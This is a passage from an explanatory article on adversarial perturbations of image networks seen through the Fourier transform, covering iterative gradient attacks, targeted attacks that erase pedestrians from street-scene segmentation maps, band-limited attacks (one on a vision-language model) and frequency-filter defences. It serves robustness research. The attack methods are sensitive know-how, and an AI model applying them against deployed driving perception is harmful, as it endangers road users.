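# Fourier analysis of adversarial images and Wiener filtering as a defence for image segmentation

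## Segmentation networks, adversarial images and the Fourier transform

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture plus a small, computed disturbance that makes a neural network err. To a person, the picture usually looks unchanged. Some researchers study the disturbance pixel by pixel, while others use the Fourier transform to rewrite it as a sum of waves and measure how much of it lies in slow changes across the picture and how much in fine, rapid ones. If the disturbance sits at frequencies where the picture itself has little content, a possible defence is to put a filter in front of the network that turns those frequencies down. Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, built such a defence from the Wiener filter, a standard noise-removal tool in signal processing, and tested it on networks that label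 street scenes.

### What a segmentation network produces

An image classification network assigns one label to a whole picture, while a semantic segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, pedestrian or sky. It outputs a probability for each class at each pixel, and the predicted map shows the most likely class. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes how one prominent design, the fully convolutional network (FCN), produces this map. An encoder shrinks the image step by step to a coarse grid of features, and a decoder enlarges that grid to full size, mixing in finer detail from earlier layers. This shrinking and enlarging is also the likely origin of the grid patterns in the spectra of adversarial perturbations. Kapoor and colleagues worked with an FCN and with ICNet, a faster network that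 processes the image at three resolutions in separate streams and then merges them.

Both networks were trained on Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced this collection of street scenes, recorded from a moving vehicle in 50 cities, mostly German, from spring to autumn and deliberately not in heavy rain or snow. Annotators outlined every object by hand in 5,000 of the images, each 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, taking more than an hour and a half per image. Of these, 2,975 are for training and 500 for validation. The labels of the other 1,525 are not public, which is presumably why Kapoor and colleagues report their results on the 500 validation images. No city contributes to more than one of these sets, so a network is always tested on streets that were not in its training data.

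The usual score is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, count the pixels that have its label both in the prediction and in the true map (true positives, TP), the pixels that have it only in the prediction (false positives, FP), and the pixels that have it only in the true map (false negatives, FN). Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

which is the overlap of the predicted and the true region divided by their union. The mIoU is the average of this number over all classes, in per cent.

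For example, a picture of 100 pixels might have 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian. If the network labels 8 pixels as pedestrian and 6 of those are correct, the pedestrian class has a TP of 6, an FP of 2 and an FN of 4, so its IoU is 6/12, or 50%. The road class has a TP of 88, an FP of 4 and an FN of 2, so its IoU is 88/94, or 93.6%. The mIoU is therefore 71.8%, although 94% of the pixels are labelled correctly. If an attack makes the network label all 100 pixels as road, the share of correct pixels falls only to 90%, but the mIoU falls to 45% because the pedestrian IoU is then zero.

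The drop is much smaller with more classes. Cityscapes has 30 labelled classes, but Cordts and colleagues leave out the rare ones and score 19. If a class with an IoU of 57% disappears completely from the predictions, that class alone lowers the 19-class mean by three points. Cordts and colleagues also add up the pixel counts over the entire test set before calculating IoU, so large objects count more than small ones. As a low baseline, a fixed map that assigns each position its most common training label, regardless of the image, scores about 10%. The ICNet that Kapoor and colleagues used scores 67.25% on clean validation images, and their FCN scores 48.48%.

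### How an attacker computes a perturbation

An adversarial image is x + r, where x is the clean image and r is the adversarial perturbation. A budget, epsilon, limits the size of r, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image. Most attacks in this literature use a max-norm budget, under which no pixel value may change by more than epsilon on the scale from 0 to 255. Kapoor and colleagues used budgets of 5, 10 and 40, usually 10. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stayed at 16 or below for most of their experiments, because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all.

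*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple account of why so small a change matters. A single unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign, every term increases the sum, for a total increase of epsilon times n times the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on the change to each pixel stays fixed. Random changes of plus or minus epsilon mostly cancel, and their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. A Cityscapes image in three colours has about 6.3 million values, so for weights of similar size the aligned change would move the sum about 2,500 times as far as random changes would. No real segmentation network is one big weighted sum, so that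 ratio should not be taken literally, but the argument explains why networks that tolerate random noise can fail under a computed perturbation of the same strength.

For a real network the gradient takes the place of the weights. Let J be the loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct labels y. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, gives the slope of J with respect to every pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size epsilon along the sign of that slope. In their best-known example this turned a "panda" at 57.7% confidence into a "gibbon" at 99.3%, with changes no larger than the smallest step of an 8-bit image. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step with a smaller size alpha:

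$$r_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x + r_t,\, y))\big), \qquad r_0 = 0.$$

At each step, the attack determines whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves the value by alpha in that direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. The next step starts from the new image. Repeating the step helps because the gradient changes as the image changes. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one grey level per step. Kapoor and colleagues ran 20 steps. In their momentum version of the attack, where earlier gradients still influence the current step, the step size is epsilon/20, or half a grey level at a budget of 10. With a random starting point within the budget, the loop becomes projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard benchmark attack according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation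 Models* (2025).

A classifier predicts one label per image, while a segmentation network predicts about two million for a Cityscapes image and averages its loss over all of them. The attacker therefore has to choose what the false map should look like. One option is to erase a class, which is dangerous because the resulting map looks plausible. Metzen and colleagues take the network's own prediction, replace every pedestrian pixel with the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, and use the result as a target map. The attack loop then runs with a minus sign, so that it moves the prediction towards the target instead of away from the true labels. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows street scenes in which pedestrians or cars vanish this way while the other classes stay intact.

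Other attackers want to spoil the whole map. The "iterative mirror" attack in the tests by Kapoor and colleagues uses the network's prediction flipped left to right as its target. Another attack, which they call Mopuri after one of its inventors, uses neither a target map nor an image. It searches for a perturbation that increases the activations in chosen layers of the network, and the attacker can then add that perturbation to any image. A reusable perturbation is useful against a live camera running at 20 frames per second, because computing a new one for each frame is hardly feasible.

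A change to the image that gives one pixel its label in the target map may make another pixel lose its own. Pixels that already have the desired label also still contribute to the gradient, because more confidence lowers the loss further. Metzen and colleagues therefore drop a pixel from the loss once the network assigns it the desired label with more than 75% confidence.

The drop in mIoU depends heavily on the attack's goal. Kapoor and colleagues report that, for undefended ICNet at a budget of 10, the attack of Metzen and colleagues on pedestrians lowers the mIoU from 67.25% to 65.73%, while the momentum attack on the same class lowers it to 20.39%. Both attacks nominally erase pedestrians, but the momentum attack's objective only lowers the pedestrian score and includes nothing to preserve the rest of the map. The 65.73% could mean that the attack of Metzen and colleagues removed many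 pedestrians and left everything else alone, or that it mostly failed. Only the IoU of the pedestrian class could show which happened.

Attacks on a defence that filters the input differ in whether the attacker computes the gradient through the filter. In a filter-unaware attack, which Kapoor and colleagues call the grey-box setting, the attacker computes the perturbation r on the network alone, and the filter is applied afterwards. In a filter-aware attack, their white-box setting, the attacker treats the filter and network as one system and looks for a perturbation that still works after filtering. The attacker knows the network's weights in both cases. Good performance against filter-unaware attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about the filter.

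### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For one colour channel with H rows and W columns, where x at row h and column w is a pixel value,

$$X_{k,\ell} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{w=0}^{W-1} x_{h,w}\, e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{kh}{H} + \frac{\ell w}{W}\right)},$$

with j the square root of minus one. Each entry is a frequency bin, and it belongs to the wave that completes k cycles from top to bottom and l cycles from left to right. The bin at (0, 0) is the sum of all pixel values, so it holds the average brightness. The inverse transform has a plus sign in the exponent and a factor 1/(HW) in front, and it returns the image exactly. Kapoor and colleagues run the transform over the three colour channels as well, which adds a third index but changes none of the rules below.

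Each bin is a complex number whose magnitude, or amplitude, gives the strength of a wave and whose angle, or phase, gives the position of its crests. The squared magnitudes form the power spectrum. If an image shifts sideways and wraps around at the edges, only the phases change, so the power spectrum shows how much fine detail a picture has, but not where it is. For real-valued images, the bins come in mirrored pairs. The highest frequency along either axis sits halfway through the index range, where the wave flips sign at every pixel. Printed spectra usually have the zero frequency in the centre, with fine detail towards the edges.

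The DFT is linear, because each bin is only a weighted sum of pixel values. With X for the transform of the clean image and R for that of the perturbation, the transform of the adversarial image is X + R, bin by bin. The same does not hold for power. The power of the sum is

$$|X + R|^2 = |X|^2 + |R|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}(X\overline{R}),$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. The last term can have either sign. It averages to zero only if image and perturbation are uncorrelated, which Kapoor and colleagues assume when they set up their filter. It is a real assumption, given that the attacker computes r from x.

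Parseval's theorem links the energy in the pixels to the energy in the bins:

$$\sum_{h,w} |x_{h,w}|^2 = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k,\ell} |X_{k,\ell}|^2.$$

The identity follows from the transform pair if we write the left side as x times its own conjugate, replace the conjugate with its inverse DFT, and swap the order of the sums. The inner sum is then the forward transform of x. An attacker's pixel budget therefore also caps the total energy in the perturbation's spectrum. At a budget of 10, the mean squared change per value cannot exceed 100. Kapoor and colleagues measured an average of 78.76 over their attacks on ICNet, so those attacks used, on average, more than three quarters of the energy allowed. The max-norm budget does not determine how that energy is divided among the frequency bins.

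A row of eight pixels shows how differently a perturbation's energy can be divided among frequencies. Suppose the perturbation alternates between +e and -e. In bin 4 of the Fourier transform, which represents the wave that changes sign at every pixel, all eight terms add up to a magnitude of 8e. In every other bin they cancel to zero. The energy is 8e² in the pixels and (8e)²/8 = 8e² in the single bin, as Parseval's theorem requires. If noise with the same energy is spread evenly over the bins, each bin has a squared magnitude of 8e², or a magnitude of about 2.8e. Random signs, with +e and -e equally likely at each pixel, have this flat spectrum on average.

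Both perturbations change each pixel by at most e, but a filter affects them very differently. Setting bin 4 to zero removes all of the alternating pattern, along with whatever the image itself had in that bin, but only an eighth of the noise. The difference grows with image size. A checkerboard of plus and minus e over one channel of a Cityscapes image would have a magnitude in its one bin about 1,450 times that of equally strong noise in any bin.

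Filters work bin by bin because of the convolution rule. To convolve an image with a small kernel means to replace each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, as a blur does. In other words, the result is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the image. A shift multiplies each bin by a number of magnitude one, which depends on the shift and the frequency but not on the image. So the weighted sum of shifts multiplies each bin by one fixed number, and that number is the kernel's own DFT at the same frequency:

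$$y = g * x \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad Y_{k,\ell} = G_{k,\ell}\, X_{k,\ell}.$$

Convolution in space is equivalent to multiplication in frequency. This rule is exact if the image wraps around at its edges; otherwise, it is inaccurate near the borders. For example, averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbour multiplies bin 4 of the eight-pixel row by zero and bin 0 by one, which removes the alternating perturbation and preserves the average brightness. A designer can also start by choosing a factor between 0 and 1, called the gain, for each bin, and the Wiener filter is one way to choose these gains. The rule also applies to a network's convolutional layers, but only to their linear part.

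### The power spectrum of natural images

Whether a filter can reduce a frequency without losing much of the image depends on how much of the image's power is at that frequency. Photographs of everyday scenes are surprisingly similar in how their power is distributed. It falls roughly as one over frequency squared, so a bin at ten times the frequency holds about a hundredth of the power.

*On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) computed the power spectra of 128 by 128 pixel patches from the van Hateren collection of natural photographs, then averaged them across patches and over all directions. On logarithmic axes, the result is a straight line with a slope close to -2, over more than a factor of ten in frequency and about four orders of magnitude in power. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) used larger patches of a single photograph and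 found an exponent of -2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies. The patches ranged from plain sky to branches and leaves, but their spectra differed little. This uniformity is convenient for a defence because a filter with fixed gains has to suit images that its designer has never seen.

With an exponent of -2, every octave (doubling of frequency) holds the same total energy, because the number of bins at a given distance from zero frequency grows in proportion to that distance. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes the same property in terms of a camera lens, where zooming in or out doesn't change the statistics of the pictures. The cause is less settled. One explanation in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) is that opaque objects hide parts of one another. But mammograms, where tissue is largely see-through, also have power-law spectra, typically steeper ones.

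A perturbation with a flat spectrum favours no frequency, so it is weakest relative to such an image at low frequencies and strongest at high ones. In a square image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the frequencies along each axis run from 1 to 512 cycles, which is nine octaves. If the inverse-square law held throughout, the top octave would contain a ninth of the image's energy, excluding average brightness. It would contain three quarters of the perturbation's energy, because three quarters of the frequency bins lie there, excluding the corners of the spectrum beyond 512 cycles.

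For street scenes, the inverse-square law is also least certain in the top octave of spatial frequencies. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* attributes the high-frequency end of its measured spectra to the camera and the processing rather than the scene. Cordts and colleagues interpolated the colours of the Cityscapes images from the sensor's mosaic, corrected the geometry of each frame and compressed the brightness range. All of these steps can change fine detail, so the law describes most of a Cityscapes spectrum fairly well but is only a rough guide at the highest frequencies.

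## Which frequencies mislead a network

Natural images have so little power at high frequencies that a perturbation with a flat spectrum stands out there. Many researchers went a step further and supposed that the high-frequency part is also what fools the network, in which case a defender could simply filter it out. But the energy a perturbation has at some frequency is not the same as the harm it does there. For a small perturbation r, the loss J changes by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient g times r. Parseval's theorem also holds for products of this kind, so the sum can run over frequency bins instead:

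$$J(x+r) - J(x) \;\approx\; \sum_{h,w} g_{h,w}\, r_{h,w} \;=\; \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k,\ell} \mathrm{Re}\big(\overline{G_{k,\ell}}\,R_{k,\ell}\big),$$

where G is the transform of the gradient and R that of the perturbation. A bin adds much to the loss only if both are large there and their crests line up. Energy in a bin where the gradient is close to zero has almost no effect. The power spectrum of the perturbation contains only |R|², so on its own it cannot show which frequencies do the harm.

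Attacks with a max-norm budget put a fair amount of energy into frequencies that don't mislead the network. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, which turns a cosine wave into a square wave. A square wave along one axis has about 19% of its energy (1 - 8/π²) at higher odd multiples of the original frequency (three times, five times, seven times and so on). So even if a network responded to only one low frequency, an attack on it would have some high-frequency content. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) note this effect in their own attacks in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*.

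To measure harm, researchers have to change the frequencies and see how accuracy changes. They add single waves, confine an attack to one band, low-pass filter attacked images, or swap bands between a clean image and its attacked copy. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) mentions other work that removes individual frequencies from the input, and work that measures how far an image must move along a cosine wave before its label changes.

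### The early high-frequency view

According to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019), a common hypothesis is that adversarial perturbations lie mainly at high frequencies. Several unsuccessful defences relied on this hypothesis, including repeated proposals to compress the input as a JPEG, on the assumption that compression removes fine detail. Maiya and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed a mechanism, in which convolutional networks exploit high-frequency components of images and become less robust by doing so. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) adds that people classify images mostly by low frequencies, so an attacker can change frequencies that affect the network but that people do not see.

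Maiya and colleagues think that early successes entrenched the view that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency, although the evidence was weak. Blurring and JPEG compression seemed to help at first, but most of those experiments used CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the benefit on larger images was doubtful. As early as 2019, Sharma and colleagues confined attacks to low frequencies and still had a high success rate, even against networks with defences.

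Yin and colleagues' measurements supported only a qualified version of the hypothesis. They attacked several networks with PGD and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that succeeded. Perturbations against a network with ordinary training were spread about evenly over the spectrum, so they were high-frequency only in comparison with natural images. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which learns from attacked images with their correct labels, had a spectrum much like that of natural images. Yin and colleagues also warned that these statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation.

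### Adding one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues also tested the networks with single waves. For each frequency bin, they built the real-valued wave whose DFT is zero everywhere except in that bin and its mirror image. They scaled the wave to a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and added it to the test images, with a random sign for each colour channel. They then mapped the share of images that the network got wrong for each bin.

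Every wave has the same norm, so differences across the map cannot come from how an attack distributes its energy. On CIFAR-10, the norm was 4, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and each point on the map was an average over 1,000 test images. The network with ordinary training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The same was true on ImageNet, which contains much larger everyday photographs. A single wave of norm 15.7 could push accuracy there below 30%, and certain waves of norm 24 pushed it below 10%, although a person could still recognise the pictures. Adversarial training and training on images with added random noise both made the CIFAR-10 network far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest.

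These waves are large, though. If the norm of 4 applies to each colour channel separately, they typically change a pixel value by 4/32 of the full scale, or 32 grey levels, while attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to 8. An attack is dangerous because the attacker chooses thousands of waves together so that their effects add up, and the map leaves this out. A high error rate shows that the network is fragile at that frequency, but an attacker may still be able to exploit frequencies where the error rate is low.

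The damage a wave does also depends on its sign in each colour channel. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) compared waves that have the same sign in all three channels, which look like a grey ripple, with waves whose signs vary at random. The grey ripples did more damage at high frequencies, and the random-sign waves did more at middle to low frequencies. One CIFAR-10 network looked fairly robust under random signs, yet its error rate reached 80% under high-frequency grey ripples of norm 2. A map made with only one of these settings can therefore miss a weakness.

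### Confining an attack to one band

Testing whether an attacker could succeed in a given frequency band requires an attack that stays inside that band. Maiya and colleagues modified the PGD loop to do this. They compute the gradient as usual and transform it with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the DFT that uses only cosines. They then set every frequency outside the band to zero, transform back, and take the step with the result. The lower the network's accuracy after the attack, the more vulnerable it is in that band. With a max-norm budget, the attack takes the sign of the band-limited gradient, which puts some energy back outside the band. A budget on the sum of squares avoids this.

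Maiya and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ResNet-18, a standard convolutional classifier, with 64 frequencies numbered from coarse to fine. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8, high-frequency attacks worked better against a network with ordinary training, but low-frequency attacks worked better after adversarial training. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels), at a budget of 4, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum but did not change the trend from low to high frequencies. The gradients of the networks trained on these two datasets were concentrated at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the harmful band depends on the dataset and that adversarial perturbations are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon.

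Another of their experiments suggests why. They randomly deleted some of the frequencies in one band from images and trained networks on the result. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Heavy deletion in the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. It seems that a CIFAR-10 network can get most of what it needs from fine detail, while an ImageNet network can't, and that attacks do their damage in the frequencies the network relies on.

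*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of this kind. It attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images in words, on 400 multiple-choice questions at a budget of 8. The attack loop projects the perturbation into the band after the sign step, which removes most of the leak, although the final clipping to the budget can bring a little back. The success rate was 0.79 when the attack was confined to low frequencies, 0.82 when it was confined to high frequencies and 0.81 without restriction. The gap between the two bands is 13 questions out of 400, which could easily be chance.

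So an attacker of this model doesn't need the high frequencies. It is less clear whether the two bands are equally harmful. Wani and colleagues report that random noise restricted to either band already changed about half of the model's answers, so a computed attack at a budget of 8 may succeed nearly everywhere. A smaller budget might better show any difference between the bands.

A band-limited attack shows how much perturbations confined to one frequency band can mislead a network, which a defender needs to know before trusting a filter. It doesn't show which frequencies in an unrestricted perturbation cause the network's errors.

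### Low-pass filtering an attacked image

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested which frequencies in adversarial images mislead a network. They transformed each finished adversarial image with the DFT, kept only the frequencies within a circle around zero frequency, transformed the result back and gave the blurred image to the network. They repeated this with progressively wider circles, and did the same with clean images for comparison. The main experiments used PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, against four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet).

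On clean images, accuracy rises as the circle widens. On attacked images, it rises to a peak of around 40% and then falls to 0.0%, because widening the circle restores both image content and perturbation, and the effect of the perturbation eventually becomes larger. The curve has the same shape on CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet, and for three other attacks, though the peak's position can differ between datasets. When the circle is narrow, accuracy is almost the same on clean and attacked images. Chen and colleagues infer that attacks on convolutional networks work through the middle and high frequencies, and that filtering these out can effectively reduce the networks' vulnerability.

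This test's weak point is that a narrow filter also ruins clean images. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) provide the control in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They gave low-pass-filtered clean CIFAR-10 images to three ResNet-18 networks, each trained differently. The filter keeps the lowest k by k square of the 32 by 32 frequency bins. The last column gives accuracy on unfiltered images under a 20-step PGD attack.

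| Training of the network | k = 8 | k = 12 | k = 16 | k = 20 | k = 24 | No filter | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.93% | 26.67% | 46.71% | 80.58% | 90.31% | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| On low-pass-filtered images (k = 16) | 45.29% | 84.87% | 91.45% | 92.02% | 92.06% | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 57.82% | 73.25% | 78.63% | 80.71% | 81.41% | 81.98% | 51.69% |

With k = 8, the ordinary network classifies only 17.93% of clean images correctly, and guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so an attack can hardly lower its accuracy. Similarly low accuracy on clean and attacked images at narrow filters is therefore weak evidence that the low frequencies of the perturbation are harmless. The problem is worse on Tiny ImageNet, where the ordinary network of Huang and colleagues has only 18.42% accuracy on clean images even at half the full bandwidth.

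The second row of the table shows that the blurred images hold enough information, since a network trained on them reaches 91.45% at k = 16. But the same network drops to 0.05% under attack, because it depends on low frequencies and PGD finds a perturbation there. The recovery to 40% in Chen and colleagues' experiment applies only to perturbations that the attacker computed without the filter. Low-frequency perturbations are a problem for any defence of this type, because a filter that preserves the image has to let them through.

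Maiya and colleagues also object that a fair comparison would remove the low frequencies too and check whether the attack still works. They add that accuracy would then collapse with or without an attack, because the correct label depends so heavily on low frequencies.

### Swapping bands between clean and attacked images

Chen and colleagues avoid both problems in another experiment. They take the frequencies inside the circle from the attacked image and those outside it from the clean image, or the other way round, and transform the mixture back. The DFT of the attacked image is X + R, so the mixture has the transform

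$$M\,(X+R) + (1-M)\,X \;=\; X + M R,$$

where M is 1 inside the circle and 0 outside. This is the complete clean image plus the low-pass-filtered perturbation. The network sees all of the picture's own content, and any errors beyond its usual ones come from the chosen part of the perturbation.

By the same algebra, this experiment differs only in the shape of its filter from one by Huang and colleagues, who filtered the perturbation and added it to the clean image. The results agree on CIFAR-10, where the high-frequency part of the perturbation harms a ResNet-18 with ordinary training more than a low-frequency part with the same number of bins does. But either part can reduce accuracy to almost zero if its band is wide enough.

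On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found the opposite order, and on Tiny ImageNet the harm came mainly from low frequencies. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so resolution can't be the whole explanation. Something about the images or the classes must change which frequencies the network uses. To check this, they made wave-by-wave error maps like those of Yin and colleagues. The networks for both CIFAR collections were sensitive to low and high frequencies alike, while the Tiny ImageNet network was much more sensitive to low ones.

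This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who report that middle and high frequencies matter for convolutional networks on all three datasets. But they swapped bands only on CIFAR-10. For the other two, they relied on low-pass filtering, which can hide the harm done by low frequencies because accuracy is already low on blurred clean images. When the two methods disagree, adding a filtered perturbation to an intact image gives better evidence.

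Band swapping also has limitations. It divides up one finished perturbation, so if an attack puts most of its energy into one band, that band will look more harmful even if the network is equally sensitive to all frequencies. Two parts of the perturbation that do little separately may also be effective together. Like the low-pass test, band swapping doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the restriction.

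### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them. Chen and colleagues repeated the low-pass test on CIFAR-10 with three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B). Accuracy on attacked images again rises and then falls to 0.0%, but it starts to fall at lower frequencies than in the convolutional networks. Even with narrow filters, the transformers are 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, while the convolutional networks show almost no gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that the low and middle frequencies already do damage in transformers, and they found the same on the other datasets and with the other attacks.

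The difference may be real, but the test is not ideal for showing it. If transformers cope better with blurred clean images, their accuracy with narrow filters has further to fall under attack, and a gap can appear that would not show in a convolutional network. Image size may also affect the result, because transformers such as ViT-B/16 usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels. If Chen and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to fit, nearly all of the original content would lie in the lowest seventh of the frequency range along each axis, and any network that uses this content would look sensitive to low frequencies, whatever its architecture. Swapping frequency bands for both types of network at the same image size would be a cleaner comparison.

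Even so, a defender shouldn't assume that a filter designed for a convolutional network will suit a transformer.

### A low-frequency spectrum does not make a network robust

Adversarial training moves the harmful frequencies downwards, at least on CIFAR-10. In Chen and colleagues' band-swapping test, the perturbation's middle and high frequencies did most of the damage to an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies did most of the damage to an adversarially trained one. They also averaged the spectra of 1,000 images before and after the attack, and found that perturbations against the adversarially trained network had more low- and middle-frequency content and less high-frequency content than those against the ordinary one.

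In both cases, though, the attacked images differed most from the clean ones at high frequencies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chen and colleagues plot the logarithm of the ratio between the two amplitudes. Clean images have low amplitudes at high frequencies, so even a perturbation with a flat spectrum would stand out there.

Learning to ignore high frequencies isn't enough to make a network robust, despite the shift seen under adversarial training. The network that Huang and colleagues trained on low-pass-filtered images had 92.03% accuracy on clean images and 0.05% under attack. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested in more detail whether ignoring high frequencies makes networks robust. They started with neurally guided networks, which learn to classify images while also learning to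 match recordings of activity in the human visual cortex. Earlier work had shown that these networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, especially when the recordings come from later stages of visual processing.

Shao and colleagues attacked the guided networks and several control networks with PGD and calculated how each perturbation's power was distributed over frequency. Robustness correlated especially strongly with the share of power between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98), a band that earlier research had identified as critical for human object recognition. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and -0.81 for those from 56 to 112.

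They then trained new networks to favour particular bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images they scrambled the phases outside the chosen band, which destroys edges and shapes there but leaves the power spectrum unchanged. The perturbation spectra shifted as intended, but networks steered towards the band with the 0.98 correlation became less robust than the baseline, and stronger steering made them even less robust. Steering towards low frequencies brought modest gains at best, even though it changed the spectra much more than neural guidance had. Steering towards both bands together also left networks less robust than the baseline.

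Shao and colleagues measure what a network relies on by the power of a perturbation, which may not match the harm it does. Even so, their result shows that a spectrum is not a reliable guide to robustness, because a correlation of 0.98 between the two disappeared when they deliberately changed the spectrum. They suspect that the guided networks are robust because of how they organise images internally, and that the change in spectrum is a by-product.

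*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports a milder case of the same mismatch. The study placed a simple classifier on top of features from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. On CIFAR-10, this classifier had low sensitivity at high frequencies, much like an adversarially trained network. It withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

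### What remains of the high-frequency claim

Adversarial perturbations do not have to be high-frequency. Attacks confined to low frequencies work, and on some datasets the low-frequency part of an ordinary perturbation is the more harmful one. The high frequencies do more harm when an attacker runs a standard attack on a convolutional classifier that had ordinary training on CIFAR-10. In that case, a low-pass filter that the attacker did not take into account can undo part of the damage. Such perturbations also have more high-frequency content than natural images, but so would random noise.

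No known rule predicts which frequency band will mislead a new network on a new dataset. Huang and colleagues propose that attacks with full access to a network find whichever frequencies it is sensitive to. This fits most of these results, but someone must still measure the network's sensitivity before predicting the band. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the findings in the literature as contradictory and cites attacks that improved by targeting low and high frequencies together. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) wrote that it "remains elusive" whether attacks should rely on certain frequencies.

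These results are also hard to apply to street scenes because all of the experiments used networks that give one label or answer per image. A segmentation network has to place the boundary of a pedestrian to within a few pixels, so fine detail could matter more to it than to a classifier, but this is a guess that the classification results can't settle. The meaning of "high frequency" also depends on the size of the image. The finest horizontal wave in a CIFAR-10 image has 16 cycles, but in a Cityscapes image each cycle of such a wave would be 128 pixels long, wider than many of the pedestrians.

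Spectra of attacks on segmentation networks, such as those of Kapoor and colleagues, show which frequencies contain the perturbation's energy, but not which ones mislead the network. To find out, one would add the perturbation to a clean street scene one frequency band at a time and compute the mIoU for each band. Attacks that erase pedestrians and attacks that corrupt the whole segmentation map would need separate measurements, because they may depend on different frequencies.

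## How a network's layers shape the spectrum of a perturbation

Kapoor and colleagues found a regular grid of bright points in the spectra of perturbations computed on ICNet, and a box in the spectra of those computed on their FCN. Neither pattern depended much on the street scene or on the attack, so a defender could fit one filter in advance. The patterns probably come from the gradient, which backpropagation carries from the network's output back through every layer. Some layers leave a regular pattern in it.

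### Subsampling puts zeros into the gradient

The simplest way to shrink a row of values is to keep every s-th one and discard the rest. Let x be a row of sN values and y the N values that remain, so that $y_n = x_{sn}$. A discarded value has no influence on the output, so the slope of the loss there is zero. A kept value has the same slope as its copy in y. If g is the gradient at y and u the gradient at x, the backward step is

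$$u_m = \begin{cases} g_{m/s} & \text{if } m \text{ is a multiple of } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

which inserts s - 1 zeros after every value. The DFT of the longer row is

$$U_k = \sum_{m=0}^{sN-1} u_m\, e^{-j2\pi \frac{km}{sN}} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} g_n\, e^{-j2\pi \frac{k\,sn}{sN}} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} g_n\, e^{-j2\pi \frac{kn}{N}} = G_{k \bmod N}.$$

The second step drops the zero terms, and the third cancels the factor s. The result stays the same when k increases by N, so the sN bins of U hold s copies of the spectrum of g, side by side. *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) derives the same rule for a factor of two and applies it to layers that enlarge feature maps in the forward pass, where zero insertion is called "bed of nails" interpolation.

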